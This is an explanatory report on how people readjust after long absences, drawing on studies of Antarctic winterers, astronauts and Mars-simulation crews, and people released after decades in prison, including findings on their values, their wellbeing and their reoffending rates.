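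Alexander Kumar, a British doctor, spent nine months of 2012 with twelve other people at Concordia, a French-Italian station on the high Antarctic plateau, and described his return for Nautilus. Back in England, he had trouble choosing between two kinds of coffee. He alternated between feeling anxious and underwhelmed, and found it hard to connect with friends and relatives at a reunion. He felt increasingly detached over the first few weeks and took months to feel normal. He later felt more attached than ever to the place where he had grown up.

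His account describes a delayed dip followed by recovery, much as the W-curve predicts. A programme that checked on him only at the airport would have missed the dip. One person's experience can't re-establish the theory as a general rule, but it shows that someone can feel worse after a month at home than on the first day.

Other returnees are more bored than overwhelmed. John Long's memoir *Mountains of Madness* (2001) describes the adjustment as harder than one would imagine. Long kept steering conversations back to Antarctica until other people made him aware of it, and ordinary life seemed mundane after the excitement of collecting specimens. Crewmates share memories that friends at home don't have, and some stay close. Four of the 24 teams represented in Van Puyvelde and colleagues' study were still in regular contact, and one met every year.

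Most of the Australian expeditioners whom Nash and colleagues interviewed were on fixed-term contracts, so coming home often means looking for a job. In Van Puyvelde and colleagues' interviews, people nearing the end of a mission were unsure about both their careers and fitting back in. Some complained that organisations had screened them thoroughly before departure but gave little or no attention to how they got on afterwards. The Australian programme, however, does hold psychological debriefs.

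The desire to return to Antarctica can outlast the discomfort of coming home. Kumar's urge to go back took longer to fade than his detachment, and one of his crewmates returned to Concordia for a fourth winter. Long writes that many veterans swear they will never go again and are first in line for the plane the next season. Some may go back because they have failed to settle at home, as Kumar suspected of his crewmate, but plenty return to a well-paid job they enjoy, in company they like. The number of repeat expeditions doesn't show which motive applies. A better test of readjustment would be whether someone could live contentedly at home without another posting.

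The feeling of moving between two worlds starts before crews leave Antarctica. In October 2025 a member of the winter crew at Australia's Davis station wrote, in a note published by the Australian Antarctic Program, about the coming return to "reality", putting the word in quotation marks. The crew member added that plenty had happened over the year in the lives of people at home.

### Coming home to a pandemic

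Winterers usually return to a society that has barely changed, so any difficulty comes from changes in themselves or their households. The crews who left Australia in late 2019 are the exception, and their return is the closest Antarctic parallel to coming back to a transformed country, even though they had been away for little more than a year. Knoff's *We welcomed the MPV Everest to resupply the station* reports that when the relief ship reached Davis in 2021, the departing team had spent 474 days there and 489 days away from Australia.

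These crews were much better informed than a prisoner without visitors or a soldier in hiding. They could call their families and follow the news, so they knew about the pandemic rules but had never had to live by them. One expeditioner told Nash and colleagues that outsiders usually watch the crew, as if in a goldfish bowl, but that this time the crew was watching the whole world. Another had read about how the virus spread and knew by March 2020 that much of the world was in lockdown, but did not expect it to last for a year or more.

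Winter crews encountered some of the distancing rules before they got home. The Australian programme required new arrivals who had not completed 14 days of distancing to stay apart from the people already on station. The newcomers wore masks and ate separately, and one found it "very weird" not to greet old colleagues with a hug or a handshake. The winter crew could therefore see the new manners in their own replacements, in a small group and with someone there to explain them.

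InPsych reports that, besides masks and distance, returning crews worried about their relatives' health, their own risk of infection, finding work and how to behave. The programme advised them to take their time and follow the lead of close family. It also tried to prepare them for what their families had been through, because relatives may have played down the worst while the expeditioner was unable to help. Even with frequent contact, crews and families did not necessarily have an accurate picture of each other, so Schuetz's explanation of why coming home is hard can apply even to people who telephone every week.

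No survey has measured how quickly these crews caught up, but one returnee, Williams, could compare this homecoming with an earlier one. Williams arrived back in Tasmania in April 2021 and told Vice, in *How the COVID Pandemic Changed Antarctica* (2021), that adapting had been "very different" this time. A few weeks after arriving, Williams was still learning and reacting, and said, "We left one world and have come back to another." Williams would already have known about the crowds, the smells and the detachment from the earlier return, so the added difficulty probably came mostly from the changes at home.

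## Do astronauts come back changed, and does it last?

Many astronauts (here including Russian cosmonauts) say that going to space changed what matters to them. Studies of what astronauts write and say in public have found some support for this. But when twelve astronauts answered a questionnaire about their values before and after a stay on the International Space Station, their priorities hardly changed. They gave their last answers within ten days of landing, so nobody knows whether their values changed as they settled back into life at home.

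### Counting values in memoirs and interviews

Most research on astronauts' values uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as broad goals that guide people in many situations. He distinguishes ten, including universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for the people one is close to), achievement, hedonism (pleasure) and power (social status and control over others). Most people care about all ten to some degree, so researchers look at how a person ranks them. Two people who both value kindness and success can still have a value gap if they disagree about which comes first.

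Suedfeld, Legkaia and Brcic (2010) applied this scheme to 125 autobiographies, interviews and oral histories by astronauts of both sexes and many nations. They compared how often each value came up before, during and after flight. A passage about protecting the planet, for example, would count towards universalism. They also counted references to spirituality, which is not one of Schwartz's ten values.

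Overall, astronauts mentioned the values of achievement, enjoyment and self-direction (independence) most often. After their return, they referred more to universalism, spirituality and power (mostly meaning social recognition). Achievement was also among the five most frequent values in Brcic's thesis *Universal values, coping strategies, and motive images of astronauts*, which used interviews, journals and oral histories from 46 members of space station crews.

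These counts are good evidence of what returned astronauts talk about, but weaker evidence that their values changed. Astronauts usually write the whole memoir after the flight, so the early chapters contain what they remember wanting, or what makes a good start to the story. Interviewers also often ask what Earth looks like from space, and almost any answer will mention the planet or humanity.

Suedfeld and colleagues found few differences in values between demographic groups of astronauts and took this as a sign of how strongly spaceflight affects people. But the similarity could also exist because space agencies choose similar people and train them for years.

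### Asking astronauts directly

For *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, Sandal and Smith (2026) questioned the same twelve men repeatedly, which reduced the problem of hindsight. The men were aged 40 to 54 and spent 168 to 215 days on the station. They answered questions roughly 60 days before launch, about every 30 days in flight, and once 7 to 10 days after landing.

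The questionnaire contains 21 short descriptions of people, such as a man who likes to make his own decisions and not depend on others. The astronauts rated how much each person resembled them, from 1 to 6. Sandal and Smith then adjusted the scores for each man's tendency to give high or low ratings. A positive score in the table means the astronauts rated a value above their own average, and a negative score means they rated it below.

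| Value | What it means | Average score | Course over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Understanding and protecting all people and nature | 0.63 | No clear change |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | 0.53 | Fell, then rose |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 0.47 | No clear change |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 0.35 | No clear change |
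| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | −0.12 | No clear change |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that might upset others or break norms | −0.19 | No clear change |
| Security | Safety and stability | −0.24 | Fell, then rose (weaker evidence) |
| Achievement | Success through showing competence | −0.31 | No clear change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | −0.70 | Rose, then fell |
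| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | −0.74 | Rose, then fell, but ended higher than before the flight |

To find these patterns, Sandal and Smith numbered the surveys from 1 to 9 and fitted an equation to the answers. Simplified, it reads:

score = a + b × survey number + c × (survey number)²

The curve for benevolence (b = −0.21, c = 0.02) falls at first and later rises. Its lowest point is at 0.21 ÷ (2 × 0.02), or about the fifth survey, near the middle of the mission. Three new crew members usually replaced three others around that time, so the men may have been working out their place in a new group.

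Soon after landing, the ranking looked much as it had before launch. The one notable exception was power, which had moved from the bottom to above hedonism. Sandal and Smith compared the two rankings on a graph, without a separate statistical test, and had no comparison group of people who stayed on Earth. Because the scores are relative, power can also rise when a man cares less about other things.

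The result for power still deserves some weight because studies using other methods found similar changes. Suedfeld and colleagues found it in public texts. Sandal and Smith also cite a Russian study that used a different psychological test and found a stronger emphasis on dominance and independence after flight. Suedfeld and colleagues suggested that returning astronauts may be thinking about how the mission could help their careers. The ceremonies and interviews that greet them also give them more status to think about. If so, part of the change comes from how people on Earth treat astronauts, and that part may fade as they receive less attention.

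The evidence on universalism is less consistent. Astronauts referred to it more after flight, but their questionnaire scores for it did not rise. It was already their highest-ranked value, so the scores may have had little room to rise. They may also have needed longer than ten days to decide what the experience meant to them.

The two methods give different results even for what astronauts value in general. Enjoyment is one of the most common themes in the public texts, while hedonism ranks near the bottom in the questionnaire results. Someone can write at length about the fun of floating without ranking pleasure above loyalty or fairness. Sandal and Smith suggest using both methods on the same astronauts, which would help distinguish a change in priorities from a change in what people talk about.

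### Do astronauts feel better for having gone?

Ritsher, Ihle and Kanas designed a questionnaire about the benefits of spaceflight and reported the results in *Positive psychological effects of space missions* (2005). Every participant reported at least some positive change, but the amount varied widely. The participants fell into two groups based on their answers, and the more strongly affected group also attached more importance to what they had seen in space. The answers supported three of the five links the researchers had predicted between changed attitudes and changed behaviour.

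The psychiatrist Nick Kanas, one of the researchers, writes in *Psychiatric Issues in Space* (Psychiatric Times) that the survey had 39 participants. He adds that the beauty of Earth was a significant part of the experience and sometimes led people to change how they lived after returning. The team's second paper on the subject, published in 2006, appears to describe the same survey, so it does not count as a replication.

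The survey's questions were about benefits, and one small improvement was enough to count someone as positively changed. Like the surveys of growth after Antarctica, it had no measurements from before departure. Still, participants' answers did not vary with how long they had spent in space. This suggests that the view from space, or the achievement of getting there, matters more than the length of the separation, and that the survey is a poor guide to the effects of long isolation.

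Interviews by other researchers suggest similar changes. Voski interviewed 14 astronauts about the "overview effect", a shift in outlook that some people experience when they see Earth from space, and concluded that it had improved their attitudes and behaviour towards the environment. *The Overview Effect and the Ultraview Effect* (2020) drew partly on interviews with nine astronauts and found that seeing Earth and other bodies in space had influenced how some of them understood the universe.

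Sandal and Smith summarise an earlier study in which retired astronauts also remembered personal growth after their flights, including a greater appreciation of life. Astronauts' belief that spaceflight changed them can evidently last into retirement, though this evidence also relies on memory.

### Longer isolation in simulated missions

Space station crews are away for about half a year and can see Earth from the window. Simulated Mars missions on the ground can last longer and restrict contact more. The longest, Mars-500, kept six men in a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011.

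A 105-day pilot study in 2009 tested whether people who live together in a small group come to hold more similar values, known as value convergence. Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver (2011), in *Personal values and crew compatibility*, found no sign of this. The six men did not come to see one another as more similar, and the researchers identified three subgroups with distinct values.

In the last 35 days, the crew had more control over its work, and messages to the outside took 20 minutes each way. During this period, the men blamed more of the tension between them on differences in how they valued pleasure, care for others and tradition. Living together did not remove their disagreements about values, at least within three and a half months.

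*Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (Sandal and Bye, 2015) reports that the men on the full simulated mission came to value self-direction more, and benevolence, tradition and stimulation less. As benevolence fell, they also lost interest in group activities and wanted more privacy. *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions* (Sandal, Smith and colleagues) compares both simulated crews with 12 cosmonauts on the space station. Care for crewmates declined both in the simulations and in space, so weightlessness and real danger are unlikely to be the main causes.

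Sandal and Smith offer two explanations for such changes. People may care more about something they lack, as the pilot crew did when it ranked pleasure higher while complaining about the food. They may also care less about goals they can't pursue. Both explanations imply that values should shift back when circumstances return to normal, which fits the small difference between the astronauts' answers before launch and after landing. But the pilot crew's last questionnaire came only eight days after release, too soon to show whether any changes lasted or whether new ones appeared once the men were living at home.

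NASA has run two simulations called CHAPEA (Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog). In each, four volunteers spent 378 days in a windowless habitat in Houston, with message delays of up to 22 minutes each way. The public accounts of their return include interviews and descriptions but no measurements of the volunteers' personal values.

The first crew left the habitat on 6 July 2024, and all four members talked about it 13 days later on a NASA podcast, *After a Year on Mars* (2024). Nathan Jones, the medical officer, had got used to slow communication and needed to adjust to a phone that kept lighting up and buzzing. A hurricane then cut off telecommunications for a couple of days, and Jones joked about being "rescued". Anca Selariu, the science officer, had expected the crowd at the door to be overwhelming but found it energising. Selariu was emotional about no longer seeing the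 other three every day.

These are early impressions from a friendly interview. The crew had been out for almost two weeks and had embraced their families, but they had stayed in Houston for tests and debriefs and had not yet gone back to ordinary life. They had worn masks around other people until the day of the interview. Later that month the commander, Kelly Haston, told the news agency AFP that going to space would be harder now that she had learned "how it feels to leave your people" (Mars Daily, 2024).

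The four volunteers in the second crew came out on 31 October 2026, after a year without real-time calls to family or friends, according to *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026). The mission included a simulated two-week loss of contact with Earth. Two weeks of tests and debriefs were to follow, according to *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends* (Jspace News, 2026), but NASA gave no date for the results. The principal investigator, Grace Douglas, said the research would help NASA weigh health and performance risks against resources such as crew time, communications, food and water. Those aims concern life during a mission, so the results may include little about the months after it.

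### Going back to family and work

Returning astronauts have to regain their strength and balance in normal gravity. Brain scans of 12 astronauts showed a slight upward shift of the brain after long flights, but *Red risks for a journey to the red planet* notes that nobody yet knows whether this affects how people function.

Reports of trouble at home go back to the early decades of spaceflight. Buzz Aldrin wrote about his depression and heavy drinking in the years after Apollo 11. Kanas lists depression, anxiety, alcohol abuse and marital problems among returning astronauts, some of whom needed psychotherapy or medication. Corley's thesis *Reentry*, based partly on interviews with astronauts, flight surgeons and psychological support staff, describes depression after flight and difficulty rejoining a family. It also mentions frequent publicity travel, which may soon take astronauts away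 from home again after six months in space.

None of these accounts gives a rate. Kanas does not say how many astronauts had each problem, how many were examined, or how many would have become depressed or divorced anyway.

Better records would have limited value because so few people have been to space. If researchers examined 39 astronauts and found no case of depression, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. (When a study finds no cases, dividing 3 by the number of people gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence.) Even the much larger follow-up of Navy men who had wintered in Antarctica had too few psychiatric cases for a precise estimate.

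Pagnini and colleagues ask which good and bad after-effects follow a long spaceflight, how friends and relatives can help, and how families prepare for another mission. They say the Apollo astronauts' own reports suggest that making sense of the experience was a challenge in itself, and they expect this to matter more on longer missions. Sandal and Smith recommend that future crews keep answering the values questionnaire for longer after they land. They would also like a matched control group on Earth, but consider it hard to arrange and pay for.

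### A cosmonaut whose country disappeared

In most of these cases, home stayed much the same and researchers looked for changes in the traveller, but Sergei Krikalev's flight was different. He left for the Soviet space station Mir in May 1991 and expected to return in October. That summer the space programme combined two planned flights into one and gave a seat to a Kazakh cosmonaut who had not trained for a long stay. Krikalev agreed to stay on as flight engineer.

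The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, while Krikalev was still in orbit. He landed in March 1992, after 311 days. The launch and landing sites were now in independent Kazakhstan, and his home city had changed its name from Leningrad to St Petersburg. The Russian government had lifted most price controls in January, so a Soviet-era salary bought much less than before.

Like the Antarctic crews who missed the first year of the pandemic, Krikalev could follow events from a distance but had not lived through them. But his career continued with little interruption. Many of the engineers, flight controllers and cosmonauts he had worked with now worked for Russia, and they still needed an experienced flight engineer. In February 1994 he became the first Russian cosmonaut to fly on an American space shuttle, and in 2000 he joined the first crew to live on the International Space Station.

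Judged by his work, Krikalev's return was very successful. It is less clear whether his values had drifted from those of people at home, because there are no known measurements of them from before and after the flight. It probably helped that he returned in March 1992, when other Russians had lived in the new state for only three months and were also struggling with its prices and rules. He could learn about the new country alongside them.

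## What happens to people released after decades in prison?

People released after decades in prison come home to a country that is new mainly to them, whereas Krikalev's was new to everyone in it. The 33 people whom Budd and Pearce interviewed were aged 40 to 67, had served at least 20 years in six American states and Washington, DC, and had been home for three and a half years at most. On the ladder of well-being, 15 of them (45%) counted as thriving, 11 (33%) as surviving and 7 (21%) as suffering. These shares are only a rough guide, because in so small a group one person's answer moves a result by three percentage points.

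People who were thriving talked about steady work, a home of their own and time with their families. Those who were suffering often lacked identity documents, secure housing or a job that paid enough to live on. Technology was the obstacle people discussed most, and even signing up for medical care could mean using an online portal.

Prisons had done little to prepare them for release. Of the people Budd and Pearce asked, 81% said a long sentence had meant long waiting lists or exclusion from courses. Prisons tend to give places to people who will leave soon, so those who have been in prison longest may get help last. About four in five had no help before release with getting a driving licence or other recognised identification.

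The Sentencing Project, which published the study, wants to cap nearly all sentences at 20 years and review every sentence after ten. Evidence that prisons prepare people badly helps its campaign, and so does evidence that people do well after release. The ladder ratings are harder to slant than the choice of quotations, because the interviewees gave the ratings themselves. But the study's recruitment method favoured people with support, which may have raised the ratings.

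### Living with unfamiliar technology

Older people leaving Australian prisons also describe struggling with digital technology. *Population ageing, incarceration and the growing digital divide* (Hwang, Hagos and colleagues, 2024) draws on phone interviews with 15 people aged 47 to 69 who had left prison in the previous two years. They saw digital skills as a matter of survival because they needed them to claim benefits, look for work, use a bank account and report to parole. One spent the three-hour drive home figuring out how a phone worked.

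Most people can learn to use a phone within weeks, but the embarrassment may last longer. In an article for the University of New South Wales, Hwang quotes a former prisoner: "You want to fit in, you want to be invisible". Someone who can't work a ticket machine attracts attention, and people who fear that others will guess where they have been may start avoiding such situations and so see fewer people. Another interviewee thought this fear kept many former prisoners away from community computer classes.

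One of the Australians said the gap becomes serious after about five to seven years inside. That is one person's estimate, but it suggests the trouble depends on how much daily life has changed as well as on how long someone was away. A prisoner who was inside when smartphones arrived missed more than one who served the same number of years when daily life was changing more slowly.

We can learn less about very long absences from these interviews than from the Sentencing Project's. The Australians had spent between nine months and 35 years of their lives in prison, and for at least nine of the 15, that time was interrupted by periods at home. Hwang and colleagues also did not compare them with people of the same age who had never been to prison, many of whom struggle with apps and online forms too.

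### People who grew up in prison

Some American returnees went to prison so young that they had no adult life to come back to. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory life sentences without parole for crimes committed before the age of 18. In 2016 it applied the ruling to people already serving such sentences. More than 1,000 of these "juvenile lifers" have since come home.

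*Incarcerated as a child, reentering as an adult* (2025) draws on interviews with 47 former prisoners in Philadelphia. They had entered prison at about 16 and served 33 years on average, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, an American campaign group. They had trouble with romantic and family relationships and with the pace of modern life, but none had been arrested since their release. In *A First Look at the Reentry Experiences of Juvenile Lifers Released in Philadelphia*, a survey of 112 people, most described their return as relatively successful.

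People released after decades in prison describe a great deal of pleasure, which studies of hardship easily miss. For *I Wouldn't Change Who I've Become*, Abrams, Canlione and Washington (2022) interviewed nine men in California who had served an average of 26 years for killings in their youth. One man, given the name Julian, had been to the same pancake restaurant 11 times in his first six months out. Another loved driving and going to work, and hoped he would never get used to it.

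The same men felt ashamed of what they had done and of having fallen behind. Julian was 46 and had never had a romantic relationship. His friends in prison knew this, but the married men he now spent time with did not. Christopher married within a year of his release and took on a family with young children, but he had neither the work experience nor the wages of other men his age. Training can teach practical skills such as using a bank card, but it can't replace the experience of having a first job and a first girlfriend at 20.

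People at home may also remember a returnee as he was before he went away. At the wedding of a man called Kent, his younger brother described how Kent had once given him a stick when they were boys and sent him to hit a bigger boy. The brother told the story as an example of what Kent was like, and it hurt Kent, who had spent 30 years becoming someone else. The brother's picture of him was decades out of date, much as Schuetz would have expected.

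Abrams and colleagues recruited their interviewees through halfway houses and legal organisations, and could not locate three of the nine for a follow-up interview. If those three were doing worse than the others, the later interviews make the group look better off than it was.

### Why catching up can go wrong

Studies of people who served short sentences have often found that marriage, children and a job help them give up crime. Marieke Liem, a criminologist at Leiden University, has spent years studying whether this also holds for lifers. For *Post-Release Success among Paroled Lifers* (Liem and Garcin, 2014), she and a colleague interviewed 64 men from the Boston area who had served an average of 21 years on life sentences for homicide. At the time, 28 were living outside and 36 were back in prison. The researchers deliberately recruited both groups, so these numbers don't show how often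 paroled lifers return to prison.

None of the 64 men credited a partner or a child with keeping him out of trouble. Their children had grown up without them, and one daughter called her father a "telephone father". Some men started a relationship soon after release to make up for lost time, and chose badly. One had been sober for months when he moved in with a woman who used drugs, and he was soon drinking and smoking cannabis again. A New Yorker in Budd and Pearce's study who had served 37 years now meets people at the prison gate and tells them to take it slow and not try to catch up.

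Work helped more, especially work in which a prison record was useful. Of the 28 men living outside, 13 worked in counselling and similar roles, compared with 3 of the 36 who had gone back to prison. Such a job gives a man an income and a respected role without requiring him to hide his past. But employers may also have picked men who were already doing well.

Liem and Garcin put most weight on self-efficacy, a person's belief that he can manage his own life. About two thirds of the men outside explained their success by the control they had taken, while most of those back in prison blamed the economy, bad company or their parole officer. The interviews can't establish whether a sense of control helped men stay out, because it may instead have resulted from how their lives had turned out. It also did not protect everyone, since ten of the men who had gone back expressed a strong sense of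 control.

### Is there a post-incarceration syndrome?

Liem and a colleague have also argued that long imprisonment produces a recognisable mental disorder. For *Is there a recognizable post-incarceration syndrome among released "lifers"?* (Liem and Kunst, 2013), they interviewed 25 released lifers who had served 19 years on average, and compared their symptoms with those of known disorders. Many symptoms matched post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which people relive a frightening experience, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on guard. Liem and Kunst found three further features that they thought set these lifers apart:

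- institutionalised personality traits, such as distrust and difficulty making decisions
- social and sensory disorientation, such as getting lost or not knowing how to behave around strangers
- alienation, a feeling of not belonging

They concluded that the syndrome is a distinct subtype of PTSD and that recognising it could help people get treatment. Liem later wrote in the book *After Life Imprisonment* of "temporal alienation", a sense of not belonging in the present. Similarly, Liem and Elbers (2022), in *The Role of HR in LT Sentencing*, cite research on people who had spent decades in prison and came out estranged, moody, unable to settle and without a sense of purpose.

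Psychiatry has not adopted the diagnosis, as a writer for Inquest, an American publication on mass incarceration, complains. There are good reasons for this. Finding that 25 people share a set of symptoms isn't enough to establish a separate disorder. Researchers would also have to find that the symptoms occur together more often in former prisoners than in, say, refugees or adults who were abused as children. The World Health Organization already recognises complex PTSD, which combines the usual symptoms of PTSD with lasting problems with emotions, self-worth and relationships. That diagnosis may cover many of the same symptoms.

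Prison also may not have caused all the symptoms. Many lifers had frightening childhoods, and all who were rightly convicted had taken part in a serious crime, often a killing. *Resentencing of Juvenile Lifers*, Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli's study of 269 Philadelphia cases, found that 80% of the prisoners had grown up with at least one risk factor, such as an unstable family or violence, and 42% with three or more.

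Former prisoners who feel they don't belong may be seeing their situation accurately rather than showing a symptom. Leiden University's *Life after a life sentence* (2016) quotes Liem on former prisoners who no longer feel part of daily life: "And you can't really disagree with them". A man of 55 may leave prison with no career, no partner and no friends from before his sentence. Treating his trauma could help him sleep, but he would still have to make new friends.

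### Men who had committed no crime

Studying wrongly convicted people is one way to separate the effects of prison from those of a criminal past. The psychiatrist Adrian Grounds assessed 18 men in the United Kingdom who had left prison after appeal courts quashed their convictions. Fifteen had been serving life for murder, and the other three had received shorter sentences for other offences.

*Psychological Consequences of Wrongful Conviction and Imprisonment* (Grounds, 2004) reports lasting changes of personality, PTSD and other psychiatric disorders in wrongly imprisoned men. The men also struggled with practical skills, lost time and a lack of purpose, and many of the worst problems arose within their families. They resembled war veterans in these respects. In a later American study, *Experiencing Wrongful and Unlawful Conviction*, researchers interviewed 55 people cleared by courts,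 and a substantial share had clinical anxiety, depression or PTSD.

These men were innocent of the crimes they were imprisoned for, so guilt over those crimes can't explain their condition. Grounds concluded that long imprisonment itself probably caused at least some of it. This strengthens Liem's case that prison does lasting damage, but not her case for a separate disorder.

The comparison is imperfect because innocent prisoners do not have to live with guilt, but they do have to live with the courts' refusal, for years, to believe them. A man may come home distrustful because of his trial rather than his imprisonment. The 18 men had also been referred for psychiatric assessment, so they were probably in worse condition than the average person in their position. Grounds called for a study of a representative group.

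The resemblance to war veterans also suggests that isolation is not the main cause of the trauma. Soldiers and prisoners both live with the threat of violence, often for long periods. Antarctic crews are isolated without that threat, and the research on their return contains little like what Grounds found, though their absences are far shorter. Danger probably explains more of the PTSD, while absence better explains the disorientation and the sense of having lost time.

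### Isolation, poverty, stigma and parole

Much of what makes life hard after prison comes from having too little money, a criminal record and a parole officer, rather than from having been away. To judge the effect of the absence itself, we can ask which difficulties would remain without these three.

Money would solve many of the problems people face after release. Most of the people in Budd and Pearce's study had worked in prison, typically for 8 to 95 cents an hour. A Colorado participant who had served 28 years compared their finances to an 18-year-old's and expected never to have enough contributions for a state pension. Antarctic crews are well paid, so a long absence does not have to leave people poor.

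A criminal record closes off many jobs, even to people who have readjusted in every other way. One of the men in Liem and Garcin's study worked with children until the parents learned he had been in prison and his agency dismissed him. He said he then fell back into his old way of thinking. Poverty and stigma can also persist after a court clears someone's name. According to The Justice Gap's *'Stigmatised'*, researchers told British MPs that half of the victims of miscarriages of justice were homeless within six months of winning their appeals.

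Parole rules can prolong isolation. When interviewed, 85% of Budd and Pearce's participants were still under supervision, and one 62-year-old in Louisiana will be on parole until the age of 102. A New Yorker with no family in the state was allowed to leave only for business or education, so the parole officer refused permission to visit family. Of the 47 juvenile lifers in Philadelphia, 72% named lifetime parole as a difficulty, and a fifth said fees caused them hardship.

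One person can face all these problems. Karl Williams, as Budd and Pearce call him, was born in Jamaica, grew up in New York and went to prison at 35. He spent years preparing to live in New York again, but after 28 years in prison he had a few days to decide whether to accept deportation or risk staying in prison until 2031. He chose deportation, and the short notice left him unprepared for Jamaica. Officials there gave him a pastry and a box of juice and told him to go outside and use his phone, which he didn't know how to do after his long absence. Because of the stigma of being a deportee, employers paid him less and a landlady evicted him when she found out.

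Even with money, a clean record and freedom from parole, returnees would still have missed their children's upbringing and their parents' last years. They would still have to learn everyday technology late in life and be out of step with people their own age. These losses come from the absence itself and would affect anyone away that long, even by choice. No study has measured what share of returnees' suffering they cause. But most of the obstacles that Budd and Pearce's "suffering" group reported involved papers, wages, housing and permission to travel, which governments could change.

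### How many commit new crimes?

Going by official records, very few people commit new crimes after decades in prison. Daftary-Kapur and Zottoli followed 174 people sentenced to life as juveniles who had left prison in Philadelphia by the end of 2019. Police had rearrested six, and courts had convicted two, one of robbery and one of contempt. Nationally, police rearrest about 30% of people within two years of their release from a homicide sentence, so the Philadelphia rate was about 11% of the national rate. In the wider Philadelphia group, the rate was only 4.2% after five years, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center.

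In *Life after life*, Sbeglia, Simmons and colleagues extended the count to all of Pennsylvania. By October 2023, 15 of 287 released juvenile lifers (5.2%) faced new charges, most of them for nonviolent offences. Some had been out for seven years and others for much less, so the percentage will rise somewhat by the time all of them have been out that long.

California and Maryland have released older groups who mostly committed their crimes as adults. In 2011, Robert Weisberg and colleagues at Stanford University reported on 860 people convicted of murder whom California had paroled since 1995. In 2018, the Justice Policy Institute, which campaigns for less imprisonment, published figures on people freed in Maryland as a result of *Unger v. State*. In that 2012 case, the state's highest court ruled that juries before 1980 had received faulty instructions, which entitled hundreds of long-serving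 prisoners to seek a new trial.

| Group | People released | Time followed | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia juvenile lifers, to 2019 | 174 | About 21 months on average | 6 arrested (3.4%), 2 convicted (1.1%) | About 30% of people released after homicide in the US, arrested within two years |
| Pennsylvania juvenile lifers, to 2023 (includes the Philadelphia group) | 287 | Up to 7 years | 15 charged (5.2%) | 50% to nearly 90% in most studies of people who killed as juveniles and left prison in their twenties |
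| Californians paroled after murder, 1995–2011 | 860 | Up to about 15 years | 5 returned to custody for new felonies (0.6%) | Nearly half of all people leaving the state's prisons |
| Marylanders freed after the Unger ruling, to 2018 | 188 | Up to about 5 years | Under 3% back in prison | About 40% of all people leaving the state's prisons, within three years |

The rows measure different outcomes, from arrest to a return to prison, so their percentages can't be ranked. But each percentage is far below its own comparison rate, and differences in definitions are very unlikely to explain gaps that large.

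### Age and selection

Most of the comparison groups were much younger. Men leave American state prisons at an average age of 35, while the Philadelphia lifers averaged 51 and the Maryland group were in their sixties. At those ages, arrest rates would be low even if prison had not helped them.

Reoffending among people who killed as teenagers but came home young gives some idea of how much this matters. Sbeglia and colleagues cite a review of 12 studies of such people, most of whom had left prison in their mid to late twenties. In 11 of the studies, at least half committed new offences. *Juvenile Homicide Offenders* describes two small samples. In Massachusetts, 7 of 22 people (32%) had new convictions over about eight years. In Canada, 71% of 26 had new convictions by the age of 28, though mostly for minor, nonviolent crimes. These rates are several times higher than the rate in Pennsylvania,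 where people had committed the same kind of crime at a similar age.

These figures can't separate the effect of time served from that of growing older, because juvenile lifers who serve longer are also older when they leave. Someone who enters at 16 and serves 35 years is 51 on release. Growing older is the likelier explanation for the difference, since most people who offend when young stop without spending 35 years in prison.

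Parole boards add to the effect by releasing the people they consider safest. Californians convicted of murder had to satisfy a board and then a governor who could overrule it, so the state's extremely low rate partly reflects their caution. Liem and Garcin suspect that boards also prefer a particular temperament. Prisoners who question too many decisions get disciplinary reports, while those who have lost all initiative can't persuade a board that they would cope outside.

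A release that follows from a court ruling is a better test, because eligibility depends on the law rather than on someone's judgment of who is ready. In Maryland, it depended mainly on the date of a person's trial. The state's governors had refused parole to almost all lifers since the mid-1990s, so many of these prisoners would probably have died in prison. Prosecutors could still retry anyone they thought dangerous, but the evidence was decades old and they agreed to release most of the group. Social workers helped the people who were freed, so the result applies to release with support. It still suggests that parole boards could release many more elderly lifers without much danger to the public.

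Release was less automatic in Pennsylvania, where juvenile lifers needed a new sentence and then usually parole. In Philadelphia, a committee of prosecutors considered the crime, the prisoner's conduct and plans for life outside before offering a sentence. Of 537 eligible people in the state, 175 were still serving their new minimum terms in 2023, and they probably include many of the more serious cases.

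Parole refusals alone can't account for the low rate, though. Only 11 people had been denied parole, and another 13 were still in prison after their minimum term. Even if the state had released all 24 and every one had faced new charges, the total would be 39 (15 + 24) out of 311 (287 + 24), or about 12.5%. That is still well below the rates for people who came out young.

### Obeying the law and belonging

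A clean record is weak evidence that a returnee has found a place among other people. *Psychosocial Needs of Released Long-Term Incarcerated Older Adults* (Lares and Montgomery, 2020) draws on 19 interviews with people aged 55 to 82 who had been on parole and with professionals who worked with them. Many of the former prisoners had lost touch with everyone who might have helped them, and many had seriously considered committing another crime. The records above suggest that few people their age go through with it, but those who seriously consider it have hardly settled at home.

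Belonging also takes longer than going a year without an arrest. One man in Liem and Garcin's study had expected his family to welcome him, but they wanted to see that he had changed. They began to treat him differently in his second or third year out, and he now organises family gatherings. Others found a place through public life. Of the 32 US citizens in Budd and Pearce's study, 21 had registered to vote after release and 13 had voted. One New Yorker voted for the first time after 26 years in prison. Two others are on lifetime parole and, however well they behave, cannot vote while it lasts.

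Official figures on who returns to prison can even make a man who is readjusting badly look more successful than one who is readjusting well. Liem and Garcin found that some men had stayed out of prison partly because they lived as recluses and attracted no attention. Another man went back to prison after he visited his brother without telling his parole officer, who called at his house and found he wasn't home.

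## What became of the soldiers who held out for decades?

The last Japanese soldiers of the Second World War came home after about 30 years. They knew far less about their situation than people released from prison after as long, who know what year it is and why they are being freed. Shōichi Yokoi expected to be court-martialed by an army that no longer existed. Hiroo Onoda was still fighting the war. Teruo Nakamura, whose birth name was Attun Palalin, had left Taiwan when it was a Japanese colony and returned when it was governed by the Republic of China.

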